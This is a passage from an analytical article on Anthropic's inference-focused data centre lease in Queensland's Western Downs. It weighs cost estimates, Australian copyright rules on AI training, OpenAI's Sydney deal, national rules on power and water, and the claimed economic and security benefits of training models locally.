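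| **Western Downs**, capacity reported by Reuters | A$32 billion | 2.16 GW | A$14.8 billion |
| **Western Downs**, four buildings | A$32 billion | 1.44 GW | A$22.2 billion |
| **Western Downs**, construction only, before sales tax | A$14.5 billion | 1.44 GW | A$10.1 billion |
| **Anthropic's leased site in Kentucky**, developer's spending | A$4.3–5.8 billion | 0.4 GW | A$10.8–14.4 billion |

*Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West* (Craze, 2026) gives the A$32 billion figure for the four-building plan, so the third row is probably the better guide to the campus. The construction estimate is less than half that figure. Computers, power equipment, land and financing costs could explain the gap, but the published figures do not include a breakdown.

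Chips matter most here because a full set for an AI data centre usually costs more than the building. The tender estimate covered the debt and equity the developer would have to raise, so it may well leave out chips that Anthropic would buy or rent separately. Any of these totals could also exclude the cost of new power stations and transmission lines.

TeraWulf, the developer of the Kentucky site, plans to spend US$3 billion to US$4 billion on it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). w.media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lease there is worth US$19 billion in revenue. A government announcing the project could truthfully use either figure, but only the smaller one measures the developer's planned spending on the site.

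### Running Claude in Queensland without training it

Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* that one source told Reuters the Queensland site was for inference and not training. Information Age likewise reported that Anthropic was expected to run Claude there but not train its models unless copyright law changed.

To run Claude in Queensland, Anthropic would only have to load the weights of a model trained overseas onto its servers there, so it would not copy the training dataset in Australia. Claude might still reproduce a substantial part of a book in an answer, but that risk already exists when Australians use a model hosted abroad.

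If Parliament allowed training without individual permission, Anthropic could bring the dataset to Queensland and build models there, but it might also need different equipment. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas inference consists of separate requests that smaller groups of chips can handle. In July, SiliconANGLE mentioned rumours that Anthropic might work with Samsung to develop a chip specifically for inference. If Anthropic filled the Queensland building with such chips, a new law alone would not make the building suitable for training.

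Anthropic could already do some training there, such as adjusting a model using material it owns or has licensed, including documents a customer supplies for that purpose.

### OpenAI's Sydney deal and its condition on training

In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to become the first major customer of a A$7 billion data centre that NextDC, an Australian operator, planned to build in Sydney. Less than two months earlier, Rowland had ruled out the text and data mining exception that technology companies wanted, so OpenAI made the agreement knowing that the government had rejected this change.

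In September 2026, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary called copyright a "gating problem" for training. The Queenslander reported this as a warning that the company could not invest in training centres under the existing rules. She did not threaten to abandon the Sydney project. Her condition is consistent with the NextDC agreement if OpenAI treats training centres and the Sydney project as separate kinds of investment.

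Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS replied that investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". That goes too far, because companies routinely consider local law before they invest, and a project that depends on a legal change can still be real. His offer to negotiate a price was a stronger answer, because OpenAI could test whether copyright was a barrier, at least for music, by accepting it.

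NextDC's results also count against the idea that copyright was holding back data centres in general. In August NEXTDC (2026) reported capital spending of almost A$3.4 billion for the year to June, about A$400 million above the top of its forecast. It attributed this partly to faster construction to meet delivery dates agreed with customers. Its order book stood at 565 megawatts, though its customers include companies with no interest in training AI.

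### The national rules on power, grid connection and water

The mandatory rules that Albanese announced in July would apply to large data centres whether companies used them for training or inference. According to Gilbert + Tobin, operators would have to be "net-generators", putting as much power into the grid as they use. The framework would also cover grid connection, energy efficiency and water use, and the government hoped to simplify approvals that now differ between states. In August Albanese said the rules on location would keep data centres away from homes, schools, prime farmland and potential housing sites.

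MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) estimates that the full campus could use 47 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of almost 2 gigawatts. Wind and solar farms produce well below their maximum output on average. If new farms averaged 30 per cent of their maximum, Zerra would need about 6.5 gigawatts of capacity to match the campus's use, including roughly 1.6 gigawatts for Anthropic's building. It would also need storage or another supply for hours with little wind or sun.

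The states and Canberra have disagreed over which power sources should count. In September Queensland won agreement for its data centres to use existing sources instead of only renewables, according to 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026). Zerra is expected to buy renewable power and pay for its own grid connection, but it has not ruled out a gas plant on the site. A gas plant might satisfy a rule about the amount of power but do little for the government's aim of expanding renewable energy.

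Water looks like a smaller problem at this site, based on the developer's estimates. Zerra plans to cool the computers mainly with air and to reuse water in closed loops. Each finished building would need about 16,500 litres a day, after a one-off 26.9 million litres to flush and fill its cooling system. Construction would need up to 322,000 litres a day, excluding dust control, and the nearest piped supply is about 15 kilometres away. The council and the state still have to decide whether these plans are adequate.

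In August, NEXTDC described the national framework as "recommendations only", with changes phasing in from 2027. That may change, because Albanese intends to put minimum standards into law. Anthropic's building could open just as the rules take effect, so how they treat projects already under way matters to the company. Queensland is also writing its own approval rules. By early December, concerns about power, water and local effects had delayed the project, but copyright had not stopped Anthropic from signing the lease.

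### Two readings of the copyright condition

A sceptic could conclude that the condition was a bargaining position. Officials expected Anthropic to say in April that investment depended on copyright, the company did not get a new law, and it signed a lease less than six months later. Australia evidently had other attractions. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to tell ministers who wanted its investment that copyright mattered more than it did.

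Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that the companies wanted a legal precedent more than they wanted to train models in Australia, which he called "quite a cheap place to lobby for change". This motive is plausible because other countries have followed Australian technology policy before. But Walsh offered no direct evidence, and the companies would also benefit from having another place to train.

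The other reading is that Anthropic's condition was genuine but applied only to training. This fits the Treasury's wording, which tied copyright to "model development" and the data centres that go with it. It also fits O'Leary's statement and the reports that Anthropic would use the Queensland site for inference. If so, Anthropic did not abandon its condition by signing the lease, because it had never needed a new law to run Claude in Australia.

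The second reading explains more of the evidence, but both can be true. A company may be unwilling to train in Australia under current law and still let ministers believe that more of its investment is at risk than is the case. The deals rule out the broad claim that AI companies would not invest in Australian data centres without copyright reform.

The deals are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if reform failed completely. By September the government was consulting on ways to permit training, and Anthropic may have signed partly because it expected one to pass. Leasing only the first building also let it wait before committing to more. If it leased the other three for inference while the law stayed the same, the bargaining explanation would become more convincing. If Parliament allowed training and Anthropic still did none in Australia, that would support Walsh.

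### What local training would add

Most of the benefits that politicians attribute to AI data centres do not depend on training. Urbis, the consultancy that assessed the Western Downs campus for the developer, estimated that it would create 1,500 direct construction jobs, 1,400 permanent jobs on the site, and about A$760 million a year in direct and indirect value for the Queensland economy. The campus's first tenant reportedly plans to use it only for inference, which requires builders, electricians and technicians just as training does.

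The permanent jobs figure deserves some caution because the traffic forecast for the finished Queensland campus allows for only 86 car and four bus movements a day. That is 43 cars and two buses arriving and leaving, enough for perhaps 200 people. Shift work would explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. The figure is still roughly in line with official estimates elsewhere. The NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light* gives an estimate of 265 operational jobs at a A$3.1 billion centre in Sydney, a similar number per dollar of construction.

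Training might add a small number of specialist jobs, but the researchers who design a model can work from San Francisco while the chips run in Queensland. By July, Anthropic was already advertising for data centre engineers and operations staff in Australia, although it had no lease and the law had not changed. None of the official estimates separates the jobs training would create from those inference would create anyway.

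The stronger economic argument is that permission to train could bring in more data centre capacity than local customers would use. Demand for inference in Australia depends partly on how many people nearby use the model, whereas a company can train a model for the whole world in one place. The Productivity Commission found no modelling of how large this effect would be. It can't be estimated from the tender either, because Anthropic did not say publicly how much of the 1.4 gigawatts it wanted for training.

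No one has published an estimate of the extra tax either. The amount would depend largely on where Anthropic recorded its profits. If its American parent paid an Australian subsidiary A$1 billion a year to cover the cost of training, plus a margin of 8 per cent, the subsidiary would make A$80 million in profit and pay A$24 million in company tax at the 30 per cent rate. The much larger profits from selling the finished model could still arise in the United States. A subsidiary that provided inference on the same terms would pay the same tax, so training would raise extra tax revenue only if it brought additional spending.

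The effect on national capability is even harder to measure. James Paterson, a Liberal frontbencher, warned that Australia could lose national security benefits unless it moved quickly to host training centres. Walsh saw "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting a foreign company train its models there. There is little public evidence for either view. Local engineers might learn from working on the systems, and Australian authorities would have legal power over the building, but Anthropic would still own the model and decide who could study it.

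An episode in June 2026 supports Walsh's doubts. American export controls cut off Australian companies' access to Anthropic's most advanced models until 1 July. Training a model in Queensland might not have prevented this, because Anthropic would still be an American company subject to American government orders. To gain more independence, Australia would need rights that a data centre alone does not provide, such as guaranteed access to the model or control of a copy of its weights.
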